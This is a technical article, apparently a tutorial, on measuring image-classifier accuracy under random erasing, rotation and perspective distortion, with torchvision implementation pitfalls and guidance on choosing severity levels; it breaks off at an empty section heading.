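# Testing image classifiers with random erasing, rotation and perspective distortion

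## What the test is and which questions it can answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* as a function from an image to a vector of class probabilities, with one number for each name on the list. The name with the highest number is the predicted label. The list has 1,000 names for ImageNet, a large photograph collection that researchers use as a benchmark, and ten for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

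Developers train an image classifier with an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers until its labels agree with the labels people gave to a large set of training images. They then try the finished classifier on test images they held back. The share of these unaltered test images that it labels correctly is its clean accuracy. Modas (2022) points out in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that this figure usually rests on the assumption that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Photos taken in everyday use often break this assumption, for example when someone holds the phone crooked or a branch hangs in front of a road sign.

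A perturbation test imitates some of this by altering the test images on purpose. Random erasing overwrites a randomly placed rectangle with a constant or with noise. Rotation turns the picture, and perspective distortion moves its four corners so that a flat picture looks as if the viewer stood to one side. Any defined change of this kind, made before the image reaches the classifier, is a perturbation. The number that sets its strength (an angle, an erased share of the image, a corner displacement) is its severity. A severity sweep runs one trained classifier on the same test images at a series of severities and plots accuracy against severity. In symbols, if $f$ is the classifier, $T_s$ the perturbation at severity $s$, and $(x_i, y_i)$ the $n$ test images with their correct labels, each point on the curve is

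$$\mathrm{acc}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(T_s(x_i)) = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. At $s = 0$ the formula gives clean accuracy.

In an invented example, a classifier's accuracy is 80%, 78%, 71% and 55% on pictures rotated by 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°. The first 10° of rotation lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, which may be only noise if the test set is small. The next 10° lowers it by 7 points and the last 10° by 16, so the loss grows faster than the angle. These are net changes. In a set of 100 pictures, the fall from 80% to 78% could come from two pictures that the classifier now mislabels, or from six that it now mislabels and four others that it now labels correctly.

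The test requires a label-preserving perturbation, meaning that the original label is still correct afterwards. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180° becomes a 9, so a classifier that calls it a 9 has made no mistake. With photographs, the problem can be subtler. Shanmugam and colleagues show an ImageNet picture whose correct label is "palace", but pooling predictions over cropped and zoomed copies gave "dome". ImageNet has a class for each, and a close crop of a palace may well show mostly dome.

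### The same operation in training and in testing

These three operations are best known as forms of data augmentation, which means adding transformed copies of the training images to the training set. Each copy keeps its original's label, so training adjusts the classifier towards giving the same correct answer for a tilted cat as for an upright one. The aim is to make the classifier ignore the change. A test applies the same operations while the classifier's parameters stay fixed, and measures whether it does ignore the change.

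In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) used erasing both to train image classifiers and to test them. During training, they gave each image a 50% chance of having a rectangle erased, covering between 2% and 40% of its area. This reduced one network's error on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images from 5.17% to 4.31%. That result measures the effect of erasing as a training method. They then erased parts of the test images, replacing increasingly large areas with random pixel values. With half of each image covered, the network trained without erasing misclassified 75.04% of the images, and the one trained with erasing misclassified 56.36%.

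The gap between those last two numbers is large, but one network had trained on nearly the same operation used to test it. Its lower error shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence that it can recognise an object behind a hand or a lamp post, which don't look like noise-filled rectangles. Training exposure is the extent to which a classifier trained on the operation now used to test it, and a sweep doesn't compare two classifiers on equal terms if their exposure differs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, discourage training on the test's own distortions and ask researchers who do it anyway to say so clearly. The range of exposure also matters. Modas warns that random rotations of up to 10° in training might not make a classifier robust to larger ones, so a note that "the model was trained with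 rotation" is of little use without the range of angles.

### Three procedures that look similar

Test-time augmentation is the easiest to confuse with a severity sweep, because it too alters test images and feeds them to a finished classifier. Its purpose is a better prediction. The system makes several altered copies of one input, classifies each, and pools the answers, usually by averaging:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\left(f(T_i(x))\right),$$

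where $f$ now stands for the classifier's raw scores, softmax turns them into probabilities, and $N$ is the number of copies. The alterations tend to be mild. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) takes a random crop and a horizontal flip from a widely used policy; the standard policy of Shanmugam and colleagues makes 30 copies out of two flips, five crops and three scales. The gain is usually mild as well, often no more than two percentage points according to *StableTTA* (2026). Shanmugam and colleagues found the net effect nearly always positive, yet for one ImageNet network a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed were wrong after the change.

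Averaging over altered copies sometimes lowers accuracy. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested it on twelve pairings of a model with a medical image set, and accuracy fell in eleven. In the worst pairing, the accuracy of a network that classified tissue slides fell from 87.0% to 55.4% with 50 copies. The images were only 28 pixels square and the networks had trained on unaltered images, so the result may not hold for large photographs or for networks trained on altered ones. When $N = 1$, a single altered copy replaces the original, and the procedure becomes a perturbation test at one severity. The same network lost up to 43 points in that setting, more than it lost with 50 copies, so averaging had hidden part of its weakness. A tester therefore needs to know whether the product will average over copies in use. If it will, the sweep should run on the whole system,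 including the averaging.

An adversarial attack differs in how the altered image comes about. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes evasion attacks as ones that modify test samples so that they stay similar to the originals but change the prediction to the attacker's choice. The attacker searches for a harmful change, and the search usually depends on the classifier under attack. A sweep applies changes that somebody fixed in advance, or drew at random, without looking at the classifier's answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the contrast as an average against a minimum. Robustness to corruptions is

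$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right],$$

the chance of a correct label averaged over a set $C$ of ordinary image defects. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y),$$

the chance that is left after the most damaging small change $\delta$ within a budget $b$.

Rotation tests can range from random sampling to a search for the worst case. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) drew $k$ random combinations of rotation and shift for each image and kept the one on which the model did worst. With $k = 1$, this is an ordinary random test. As $k$ grows, the test approaches an exhaustive search, and accuracy can fall a lot. "Accuracy under rotations of up to 30°" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester also states how they chose the angles.

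Some tests use newly collected, unaltered photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images. It is difficult to tell what made those images harder, because two sets of photographs differ in many ways at once. A sweep keeps the photograph and its label fixed and changes one number, so that change is a candidate cause of any fall in accuracy. A sweep also costs less because it reuses existing labels, whereas Recht and colleagues needed student labellers and paid crowd workers to select correctly labelled pictures. However, a sweep tests only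 the changes that somebody thought to program, and it doesn't show whether its results carry over to real use.

### Where the method comes from

Measuring accuracy on transformed pictures is older than any of the papers above. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) mention it as an existing approach and complain that it is laborious and needs a new, well-designed dataset. For each image, they instead looked for the smallest geometric transformation that changes the classifier's label. Manitest lays a grid over the possible transformations and works outwards from "no change" in order of distance, trying the classifier at each grid point until the label changes. Distance is the accumulated change in the picture's appearance along the way, divided by a measure of the image's overall intensity. This allows shifts, rotations and changes of size to be measured on the same scale. The classifier's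 invariance score is the average distance needed to change the label over many images, and higher is better. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017), which offers a rival search method, acknowledges that Manitest is guaranteed to find the smallest transformation on its grid.

A smallest fooling transformation and a severity sweep are closely related. Suppose every correctly labelled image stayed correct up to one breaking angle and was mislabelled at every angle beyond it. The sweep's accuracy at 20° would then be the share of all test images that start out correct and break only beyond 20°. But Engstrom and colleagues found that a network's loss, a measure of how badly it does on an image, rises and falls repeatedly as the image turns and shifts. A classifier can mislabel an image at 12° and label it correctly again at 15°. The sweep misses that failure if 12° is not among its steps,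 and Manitest's score records the failure but not the recovery.

Zhong and colleagues later made random erasing popular as a training method, and they included the occlusion test as a short check near the end of their classification experiments. Hendrycks and Dietterich then standardized graded testing with ImageNet-C, which is meant for testing existing networks and applies 15 kinds of defect, such as blur, noise and fog, to ImageNet pictures at five severities each. Rotation, perspective distortion and erasing are not among the 15. The companion set ImageNet-P does include rotation and a slight 3D tilt, but as sequences of small steps used to measure how often the prediction changes from one frame to the next. Someone who wants to test the three operations at a range of strengths can follow the design of ImageNet-C but can't use its images.

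### Decisions the test can serve

A curve of accuracy against severity is useful mainly for making decisions, and it can help with at least four.

One question the test can answer is which of two models to choose. Clean accuracy can be a poor guide here, as Fawzi and Frossard found on handwritten digits. A convolutional network and a classifier of a different design had nearly the same test error, 0.7% and 0.8%, but their invariance scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. For combined rotation and scaling the order reversed, at 1.9 and 1.8. Neither model was more robust in general, so the choice would depend on which changes the camera introduces. It would also depend on how severe those changes are. Suppose the invented classifier from above, with its 80%, 78%, 71% and 55%, has a rival that scores 83%, 79%, 66% and 45%. The rival is the better choice for a fixed scanner that never tilts a page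 by more than 10°, but the worse one for hand-held phones, where 20° is common.

Another question the test can answer is whether a retrained model may replace the old one. Retraining on fresh data can leave clean accuracy at 80% while accuracy on images rotated by 20° falls from 71% to 64%, for example because someone dropped rotation from the training recipe. A sweep catches this regression if both models are tested on exactly the same altered images, including the same random rectangles. Two or three severities are enough for this, rather than a full curve, if they stay the same from release to release.

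The test can also help set the point at which a system should refuse a picture and ask for a better one. If the invented classifier must be right at least 70% of the time at any angle it accepts, 20° passes and 30° fails. A straight line between the two points crosses 70% at a little under 21°, but the points are too far apart to make this estimate accurate to a degree, so the tester would test the range from 15° to 25° in smaller steps. Unlike the other decisions, this one requires the system to estimate the angle or the missing share of each incoming picture, because it cannot apply a limit of 20° without knowing how far the picture has turned.

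Finally, a sweep can show which physical tests are most worth paying for. Physical recapture, which means photographing a printed or displayed test image with a real camera, takes staff and equipment, and few teams can afford it at every angle, distance and degree of obstruction. A coarse sweep over all three operations needs little more than computing time. If accuracy barely changes under erasing but drops sharply under a moderate slant, the slanted shots should come first.

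It helps to write down the decision before running anything, because the later choices depend on it. Comparing two models requires identical altered images for both and a record of each model's training exposure. Setting a refusal limit requires fine steps around one threshold and an accuracy figure that is reliable in absolute terms, while a screening run for physical tests needs only a rough ordering. The decision also determines how to pick angles within a range. Random draws are reasonable for accidental tilt, but if somebody gains from a wrong label, the tester should look for the worst angle, as that person would.

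## What each operation does to the image

Two programs can both rotate a picture by 20° and still give a classifier different pixels. They may fill the empty corners with different colours, compute the in-between pixels differently, or enlarge the frame. A severity therefore means little without the code behind it. Torchvision, the image library of the open-source neural-network framework PyTorch, makes a good reference because anyone can read how it works. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.transforms* contains all three operations, under the names RandomErasing, RandomRotation and RandomPerspective, with these settings:

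| | Erasing | Rotation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | `scale`: 2% to 33% of the image area | `degrees`: no default | `distortion_scale`: 0.5 |
| Other geometry | `ratio`: height over width, 0.3 to 3.3 | `center`: middle of the image; `expand`: off | none |
| Chance of being applied, `p` | 0.5 | no such setting | 0.5 |
| In-between pixels | none needed | nearest neighbour | bilinear |
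| Fill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The setting most likely to spoil a test is $p$. Before doing anything else, the erasing and perspective classes draw a random number between 0 and 1, and they return the image untouched unless that number is below $p$. In training, a mixture of altered and unaltered images is useful. In a test it dilutes the result. On average, the tester measures

$$(1-p)\,\mathrm{acc}(0) + p\,\mathrm{acc}(s)$$

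instead of $\mathrm{acc}(s)$. If a classifier gets 80% of clean images right and 60% of erased ones, the default $p$ of 0.5 gives 70%, which is half the real drop. A test needs $p = 1$. Rotation has no $p$ and always happens, so somebody who leaves $p$ alone compares a full dose of rotation with half doses of the other two.

### Random erasing

For an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, the class does the following:

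1. It draws an area share $s$ at random from the range in `scale`.
2. It draws an aspect ratio $r$, the height of the rectangle divided by its width, from the range in `ratio`.
3. It computes the height $\sqrt{sHWr}$ and the width $\sqrt{sHW/r}$, and rounds both to whole pixels.
4. If the rectangle is both lower than the image and narrower than the image, it picks one of the positions that keep the rectangle inside the frame and overwrites the pixels there. If not, it goes back to step 1.

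For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with $s = 0.2$ and $r = 1.5$, the erased rectangle is 123 pixels high and 82 wide after rounding, which is 20.1% of the area. Its top left corner can go in any of 14,586 positions. Setting both ends of `scale` to the same number fixes the share of the area erased, which is otherwise drawn from that range.

The code draws $r$ uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a rectangle twice as high as it is wide is as likely as one twice as wide as it is high. The original algorithm of Zhong and colleagues draws $r$ uniformly on an ordinary scale between 0.3 and 3.33. Since 77% of that range lies above 1, most of its rectangles are taller than they are wide.

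Step 4 causes trouble at high severities, because torchvision makes only ten attempts. If none of the ten rectangles fits, it returns the original image whole, without a warning. How often this happens is easy to work out for a square image. Setting the side to 1, the rectangle is $\sqrt{sr}$ high and $\sqrt{s/r}$ wide, and both are below 1 only if

$$s < r < \frac{1}{s}.$$

On the logarithmic scale this interval has length $2\ln(1/s)$, while the whole range from 0.3 to 3.3 has length $\ln(3.3/0.3) = \ln 11 \approx 2.40$. As long as $s$ is above 0.3, the chance that one draw fits is therefore

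$$q(s) = \frac{2\ln(1/s)}{\ln 11},$$

and the chance that an image escapes erasing is $(1-q)^{10}$. Up to $s = 0.3$ practically every draw fits. Beyond that the figures are:

| Share to erase, $s$ | Draws that fit | Images that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.02% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a classifier gets 80% of clean images right and 20% of images that have lost four fifths of their area. At $s = 0.8$ the test would give about 28%, because 13% of the images went in undamaged. At $s = 1$ it would give 80%. The ten-attempt limit can therefore make the accuracy curve rise again at its right-hand end. The rounding in step 3 makes this effect slightly larger for small images, so that between 17% and 18% of 32-by-32 images stay undamaged at $s = 0.8$.

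The simplest fix is to set both ends of `ratio` to 1. Every rectangle is then a square, and squares fit in a square image at almost any share of its area. In a 4:3 photograph, the largest square covers 75% of the area, so a higher share needs a wider rectangle. The newer version of RandomErasing, in Debian's package of torchvision 0.21, also stops after ten attempts. MindSpore, another neural-network framework, sets the limit with `max_attempts`, which defaults to 10.

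Zhong and colleagues' algorithm redraws without limit until a rectangle fits, so it always places one, but it is biased towards small rectangles. It picks the top left corner anywhere in the image and, if the rectangle extends past the edge, discards the whole draw, including the area. Large rectangles are discarded more often. A square patch covering a fraction $s$ of the image has a $(1-\sqrt{s})^2$ chance of fitting, which is 74% for a patch covering 2% of the image and 14% for one covering 40%. With a range of 2% to 40%, square patches would cover 16% of the image on average under this rule and 21% under torchvision's. Describing a classifier as trained with "random erasing, 2% to 40%" therefore leaves it somewhat uncertain how much was erased in training, unless the description also names the code.

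#### What goes into the hole

The default fill is 0, and the colour this produces depends on when the erasing happens. Most pipelines normalise an image before the classifier receives it. For each colour channel they subtract a mean $\mu$ and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

PyTorch's documentation example for erasing normalises the image first and erases afterwards. A fill of $z = 0$ then means $x = \mu$, so the rectangle has the average colour of the dataset. The usual ImageNet means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which give a slightly warm mid-grey. If the tester erases first and normalises afterwards, a fill of 0 is black and reaches the classifier as −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80 in the three channels. These values are near the bottom of the classifier's input range, while the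 grey is in the middle.

Torchvision also accepts "random" as a fill, and then draws each value in the rectangle from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This makes sense only for normalised images, where 3% or 4% of the values fall outside the range of real pixels. On an image that still runs from 0 to 1, about two thirds of the values fall outside it, with 50% darker than black and 16% brighter than full brightness. Zhong and colleagues instead draw each value uniformly from 0 to 255, so every value is a possible pixel value. Their noise also varies more, with a standard deviation of 74 brightness levels, against 57 or 58 for torchvision's noise on a normalised image.

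"Random Erasing Data Augmentation" compares four ways to fill the erased area during training: random values, the ImageNet mean colour, black and white. All four lowered the error on unaltered images. Random values and the mean colour worked about equally well, and both did better than black or white. This suggests that networks react to the colour of the erased area as well as to the missing content, but it doesn't show which fill makes the fairest test.

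The `inplace` setting, which is off by default, makes the class modify the stored image instead of a copy. If the test reuses the same images in memory for each severity, every image gains another rectangle at each step.

### Rotation

RandomRotation turns the image about its centre by an angle drawn from the range set by `degrees`. Setting `degrees=20` gives any angle from −20° to 20°, so the average turn is only 10° in either direction. To get exactly 20°, the tester must pass `(20, 20)`. Positive angles are anticlockwise. The `affine` function in the same PyTorch library can also rotate images, but it measures angles clockwise, so replacing one function with the other reverses the turn.

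The code works backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it computes the point in the old picture that belongs there. With coordinates measured from the centre, $x$ to the right and $y$ downwards, an anticlockwise turn by $t$ uses

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{old}} \\ y_{\text{old}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t & -\sin t \\ \sin t & \cos t \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{new}} \\ y_{\text{new}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

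In a 20° rotation, the pixel 100 places to the right of the centre in the new image comes from a point 93.97 places to the right of the centre and 34.20 below it in the original. No pixel lies exactly there. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, the default, copies the closest pixel, at (94, 34). Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, giving closer ones more weight. Here the closest gets 77% and the one below it gets 20%.

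Nearest-neighbour interpolation creates no new colours, but it skips some original pixels and uses others twice, so straight edges become jagged and thin lines can break. Bilinear interpolation keeps edges smooth but blurs fine detail. Both effects matter more in small images, since one pixel is 3% of the width of a 32-pixel image and 0.4% of the width of a 224-pixel one. If the original photograph is much larger than the classifier's input, rotating it before shrinking it removes almost all the jaggedness.

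#### How much of the frame is empty

By default the frame keeps its size. The corners of the picture swing out of it and disappear, and the corners of the frame are left with nothing to show. The empty share of a square frame follows from some school geometry. Give the frame a side of 1. Each edge of the turned picture lies at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, while a corner of the frame reaches out to $(\sin t + \cos t)/2$ in the direction at right angles to that edge. The corner therefore sticks out beyond the edge by

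$$k = \frac{\sin t + \cos t - 1}{2}.$$

The part that sticks out is a right-angled triangle with height $k$ above its longest side. Its two shorter sides, which run along the frame, measure $k/\cos t$ and $k/\sin t$, so its area is $k^2/(2\sin t\cos t)$. There are four such triangles, and together they cover

$$\frac{(\sin t + \cos t - 1)^2}{2\sin t\cos t}.$$

Rotating the picture by 5° leaves 4.0% of the frame to be filled. This share rises to 7.3% at 10°, 12.3% at 20°, 15.5% at 30° and 17.2% at 45°, then falls to zero at 90°. The first 10° add more than four times as much fill as the last 15° before 45°. Rotation also pushes as much of the picture out of the frame as there is fill, but it never removes anything from the largest circle that fits in the frame, which holds 78.5% of the area. It therefore usually leaves a centred object whole but may cut off part of an object in a corner.

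These figures change if the pipeline crops the image after rotating it. If it rotates a 256-pixel square image and then keeps the central 224-pixel square, no fill enters the crop until about 9°, and at 30° the fill takes up 5.8% of the crop instead of 15.5%. Two laboratories could therefore both report "accuracy at 30°" for the same classifier when one test had nearly three times as much black in its images as the other.

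The corners that rotation leaves empty get the fill value, which is black for an image not yet normalised. PyTorch finds these corners by rotating a mask of ones with the image, then inserts the fill wherever the rotated mask is zero. With bilinear interpolation, the mask has values between zero and one along the border. The pixels there blend image and fill, so the black triangles have slightly soft edges.

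Turning on `expand` enlarges the frame to fit the whole rotated image, so nothing is cropped. But the side grows by a factor of $\sin t + \cos t$, and the result must be shrunk again for a classifier with a fixed input size. At 45°, objects shrink to 71% of their original width and height, and fill covers half of the frame. Even at 10°, fill covers 25.5% of the expanded frame, compared with 7.3% of the unexpanded one.

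Rotating an image about its centre by a multiple of 90° rearranges the existing pixels without interpolation, according to the PyTorch documentation for the newer version of *RandomRotation*. A sweep over 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° on square images therefore introduces fill and interpolation damage at 30° and 60° but not at 0° or 90°. Accuracy may be higher at 90° than at 60° because the image is free of this damage, even if the classifier is no better at recognising sideways images.

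### Perspective distortion

RandomPerspective distorts an image by moving each of its four corners inwards by a random whole number of pixels, up to $d$ times half the width horizontally and $d$ times half the height vertically. PyTorch's *RandomPerspective* specifies that $d$, the `distortion_scale`, ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 0.5. At the default, each corner of a 224×224-pixel image can move up to 56 pixels in each direction.

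The code then looks for the homography, the mapping of one plane onto another, that fits these corners. As with rotation it works backwards, from a point $(X, Y)$ in the new picture to a point $(x, y)$ in the old one:

$$x = \frac{h_1X + h_2Y + h_3}{h_7X + h_8Y + 1}, \qquad y = \frac{h_4X + h_5Y + h_6}{h_7X + h_8Y + 1}.$$

There are eight unknown numbers, $h_1$ to $h_8$. Multiplying both formulas by the denominator and rearranging them gives, for each pair of an old and a new corner, two equations without fractions:

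$$h_1X + h_2Y + h_3 - h_7xX - h_8xY = x,$$
$$h_4X + h_5Y + h_6 - h_7yX - h_8yY = y.$$

Four pairs of corners give eight equations, which are enough to determine the eight unknowns as long as no three corners lie on a line. The code solves them and then looks up the value of every pixel of the new picture in the original, using bilinear interpolation by default. (The PaddlePaddle framework's counterpart to torchvision's `perspective` function defaults to nearest neighbour.) If $h_7$ and $h_8$ are both zero, as in a rotation, the denominator is 1 and parallel lines stay parallel. If either is nonzero, the scale varies across the picture, which makes it look like a slanted surface.

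A simple case shows how strong the effect is. Let the picture be a square of side 1, with the origin at its top left and $Y$ pointing down. The two upper corners move towards each other, to (0.25, 0) and (0.75, 0), and the two lower ones stay put. This is an extreme draw at the default setting, but a possible one. The eight equations then give

$$x = \frac{2X + 0.5Y - 0.5}{Y + 1}, \qquad y = \frac{2Y}{Y + 1}.$$

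The centre of the original image, $x = y = 0.5$, moves to $X = 0.5$, $Y = 1/3$. The upper half of the image is therefore compressed into the top third of the frame, and the lower half stretches over the remaining two thirds. A small object at the top edge shrinks to half its width and height, while one at the bottom edge keeps its width and doubles in height.

#### How much of the picture area remains

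Since the corners only ever move inwards, the whole picture stays in the frame, and it gets smaller. The average loss of area has a simple formula. The area of a four-sided figure depends on its two diagonals. If one diagonal spans a width $u_1$ and a height $v_1$, and the other a width $u_2$ and a height $v_2$, the area is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u_1v_2 + u_2v_1\right).$$

In a square of side 1, each of these four spans equals 1 minus two inward shifts. A shift lies anywhere between 0 and $d/2$, so it averages $d/4$, and the average span is $1 - d/2$. The width of one diagonal and the height of the other depend on different random draws, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. The expected area is therefore

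$$\mathbb{E}[A] = \left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)^2.$$

On average, the picture covers 81% of the warped image at $d = 0.2$, 56% at the default of 0.5 and 25% at $d = 1$. At the default, the remaining 44% is fill, about two and a half times the most that rotation can produce without `expand`.

At $d = 0.5$, a single image can keep anywhere from 25% to 100% of the area, because `distortion_scale` sets only the upper limit for the shifts and their actual size is random. Unlike `degrees` and `scale`, it can't be set to a fixed strength. A tester who wants the same warp for every image has to pass the corner positions directly to the `perspective` function instead of using the random class.

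#### Where the setting breaks down

High values of $d$ can produce shapes that make no sense as views of a flat picture. A flat rectangle in front of a camera always appears as a four-sided figure without dents. Now let the top left corner move inwards as far as it can, to $(d/2, d/2)$, and let its two neighbours slide towards it along the edges, to $(1 - d/2, 0)$ and $(0, 1 - d/2)$. On the straight line between these neighbours, the two coordinates of every point add up to $1 - d/2$. The coordinates of the top left corner add up to $d$. The corner crosses the line, and the figure gets a dent, as soon as

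$$d > 1 - \frac{d}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d > \frac{2}{3}.$$

The equations usually still have a solution in that case, so the code keeps running. But the denominator $h_7X + h_8Y + 1$ now passes through zero inside the frame, which splits the picture along a line. This happens in about 9% of draws at $d = 1$ and can't happen at the default of 0.5. A sweep past $d = 2/3$ mixes slanted pictures with broken ones, so a steeper fall in accuracy there would be hard to interpret. Below 2/3, every warp has a possible shape, but whether it matches a real change of viewpoint also depends on the scene.

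On small images, rounding can cancel a weak perspective distortion. The code rounds the largest allowed shift down to a whole pixel. Half the side of a 32-pixel image is 16 pixels, so any `distortion_scale` below 1/16 leaves the image unchanged. At 0.1, each corner coordinate moves by either one pixel or none. A flat start to a perspective curve on CIFAR-10 may therefore mean only that the first few severities didn't change the images.

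### Side effects compared

A sweep is supposed to vary one thing, but the number that the tester varies controls several properties of the image. For a square picture at moderate settings, the differences look like this:

| Setting | Original picture still visible | Width and height of objects | Fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing, $s = 0.2$ | 80% | unchanged | 20% |
| Rotation by 20° | 88% | unchanged | 12% |
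| Rotation by 20° with `expand`, then shrunk to fit | 100% | 78% | 39% |
| Perspective, $d = 0.5$, average | 100% | roughly 75%, but uneven | 44% |

Erasing comes closest to changing a single thing, since everything outside the rectangle stays where it was. But its severity $s$ affects the rectangle's possible positions and shapes as well as the amount of missing content. At $s = 0.05$ the rectangle can be tall, wide or square and often misses the object. A square patch that covers a quarter of the image or more always includes the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. At $s = 0.8$ only nearly square rectangles fit.

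Rotation also moves objects. In a 224-pixel picture, a 20° turn shifts an object halfway between the centre and the edge by about 19 pixels, and that shift alone might cause errors in a classifier that has only seen the object in its usual place. The perspective class also lowers resolution. When it shrinks a picture to three quarters of its width, a road sign 20 pixels across shrinks to 15 pixels, and some of the lettering may be lost even without the effect of the slant.

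A perspective curve at rising $d$ therefore partly shows how accuracy changes with object size. To separate the effects of slant and size, a tester can use the corner positions to calculate the distorted picture's area, then do a control run with the picture shrunk evenly to that area. For example, the trapezium with the halved upper edge covers 75% of the frame. Shrinking the picture evenly to 87% of its width and height leaves the same 25% of fill, without any slant.

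## Choosing the severity levels

The most common mistake in setting a severity level is to treat the maximum of a random range as the strength applied to every image. `RandomRotation(30)` in PyTorch's torchvision rotates images by an average of only 15° in either direction, and a third of them by less than 10°, so "accuracy at 30°" is an inaccurate label for the result.

### Random ranges and fixed levels

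Let $a(t)$ be the accuracy when every test image turns by exactly $t$ degrees. A uniform random draw from $-L$ to $L$ then gives, on average,

$$A(L) = \frac{1}{2L}\int_{-L}^{L} a(t)\,dt.$$

If the classifier does equally well on clockwise and anticlockwise turns, the two halves of the integral are equal and

$$A(L) = \frac{1}{L}\int_{0}^{L} a(t)\,dt.$$

When rotation angles are drawn uniformly between 0° and a limit, the measured accuracy is the average of the accuracies at each fixed angle in that range. Suppose accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% at 0° to 60% at 30°. The average is 75%, so a tester who reports it as the accuracy at 30° shows a drop of 15 points when the actual drop is 30.

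Testing at random angles underestimates the drop in accuracy at the largest angle, and the error is larger when accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster. If the drop grows with the $k$-th power of the angle, the average drop over angles drawn uniformly up to the limit is only $1/(k+1)$ of the drop at the limit, which is half for a straight line and a third for a quadratic curve. Random ranges are therefore most misleading for classifiers that stay accurate up to some angle and then fail abruptly.

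Published results that give only ranges are still of some use. Since $L \cdot A(L)$ is the area under the curve up to $L$, two ranges give the average accuracy between their limits:

$$\frac{L_2A(L_2) - L_1A(L_1)}{L_2 - L_1}.$$

With the straight line above, a limit of 15° gives 82.5% and a limit of 30° gives 75%, so the average between 15° and 30° is $(2250 - 1237.5)/15 = 67.5\%$. But the subtraction magnifies noise, so a one-point error in the 75% becomes a two-point error in the 67.5%.

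The other two operations have the same problem. Torchvision's default range for erasing, 2% to 33% of the area, removes 17.5% on average. Its perspective class draws eight corner shifts independently, and the chance that all eight exceed half of their maximum is 1 in 256. A high `distortion_scale` therefore produces many moderate warps and very few strong ones.

It is better to test at fixed levels with $p = 1$ and randomize only the direction of rotation, the position of the rectangle and the side of the image that recedes, since these aren't part of the severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C this way. The strength of the fog is fixed at each level, but every image gets its own fog pattern. Equal bounds such as `(15, 15)` also fix the direction of rotation, so the test needs a second run with `(-15, -15)` or a random choice between the two. Running both on every image also shows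 whether the direction affects the classifier's results.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, criticise benchmarks that fix five values per transformation, because the resulting images favour some strengths and skip others. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) avoids this by sampling the parameters uniformly over their whole range. Random draws work well if the tester records the angle for each image and plots accuracy against it. But spreading 10,000 images over ten intervals leaves 1,000 in each, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points at 75% accuracy. Testing all 10,000 at each of ten fixed levels reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points. This takes ten times as many classifications, which is usually practical.

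### Where the scale should end

The highest severity level determines which failures the test can find, and sometimes which model ranks first. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add changes such as snow to pictures step by step. They tested more than 40 classifiers on these pictures, and the ranking varied with the strength of the change. Hu and colleagues also found that the ranking could change when they tested seven networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with JPEG compression. One network came first at the levels used in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, but tied for fifth when the test covered every strength that people tolerate.

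There are at least four ways to choose the top, and each has a serious weakness when used alone.

#### Measured conditions of use

The most direct way to choose severity levels is to measure how much photos are tilted or obstructed in the product. Phones have sensors for the direction of gravity, so an app can log how far each photo tilts. If 99% of logged photos tilt by less than 25°, then 25° is a reasonable maximum for a test of normal use. For obstruction, somebody has to mark how much of each photo in a sample is hidden.

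When the severity levels come from a log of users' photos, the people who run the product can easily interpret a drop in accuracy. But the log contains only the photos that users sent, so it misses anyone who gave up after a crooked shot. The extremes also rest on few cases, since the top 1% of a log of 200 photos is two photos. It is worth adding at least one level beyond the log's range, because accuracy might collapse just five degrees further on, which would matter if the next version of the product attracts less careful users.

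Before launch there is no log from which to measure how strong the changes to images get, so someone has to estimate it. A checklist can help in deciding which changes to test. Hu and colleagues started from a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent, and used these to select their transformations.

#### The point where people begin to fail

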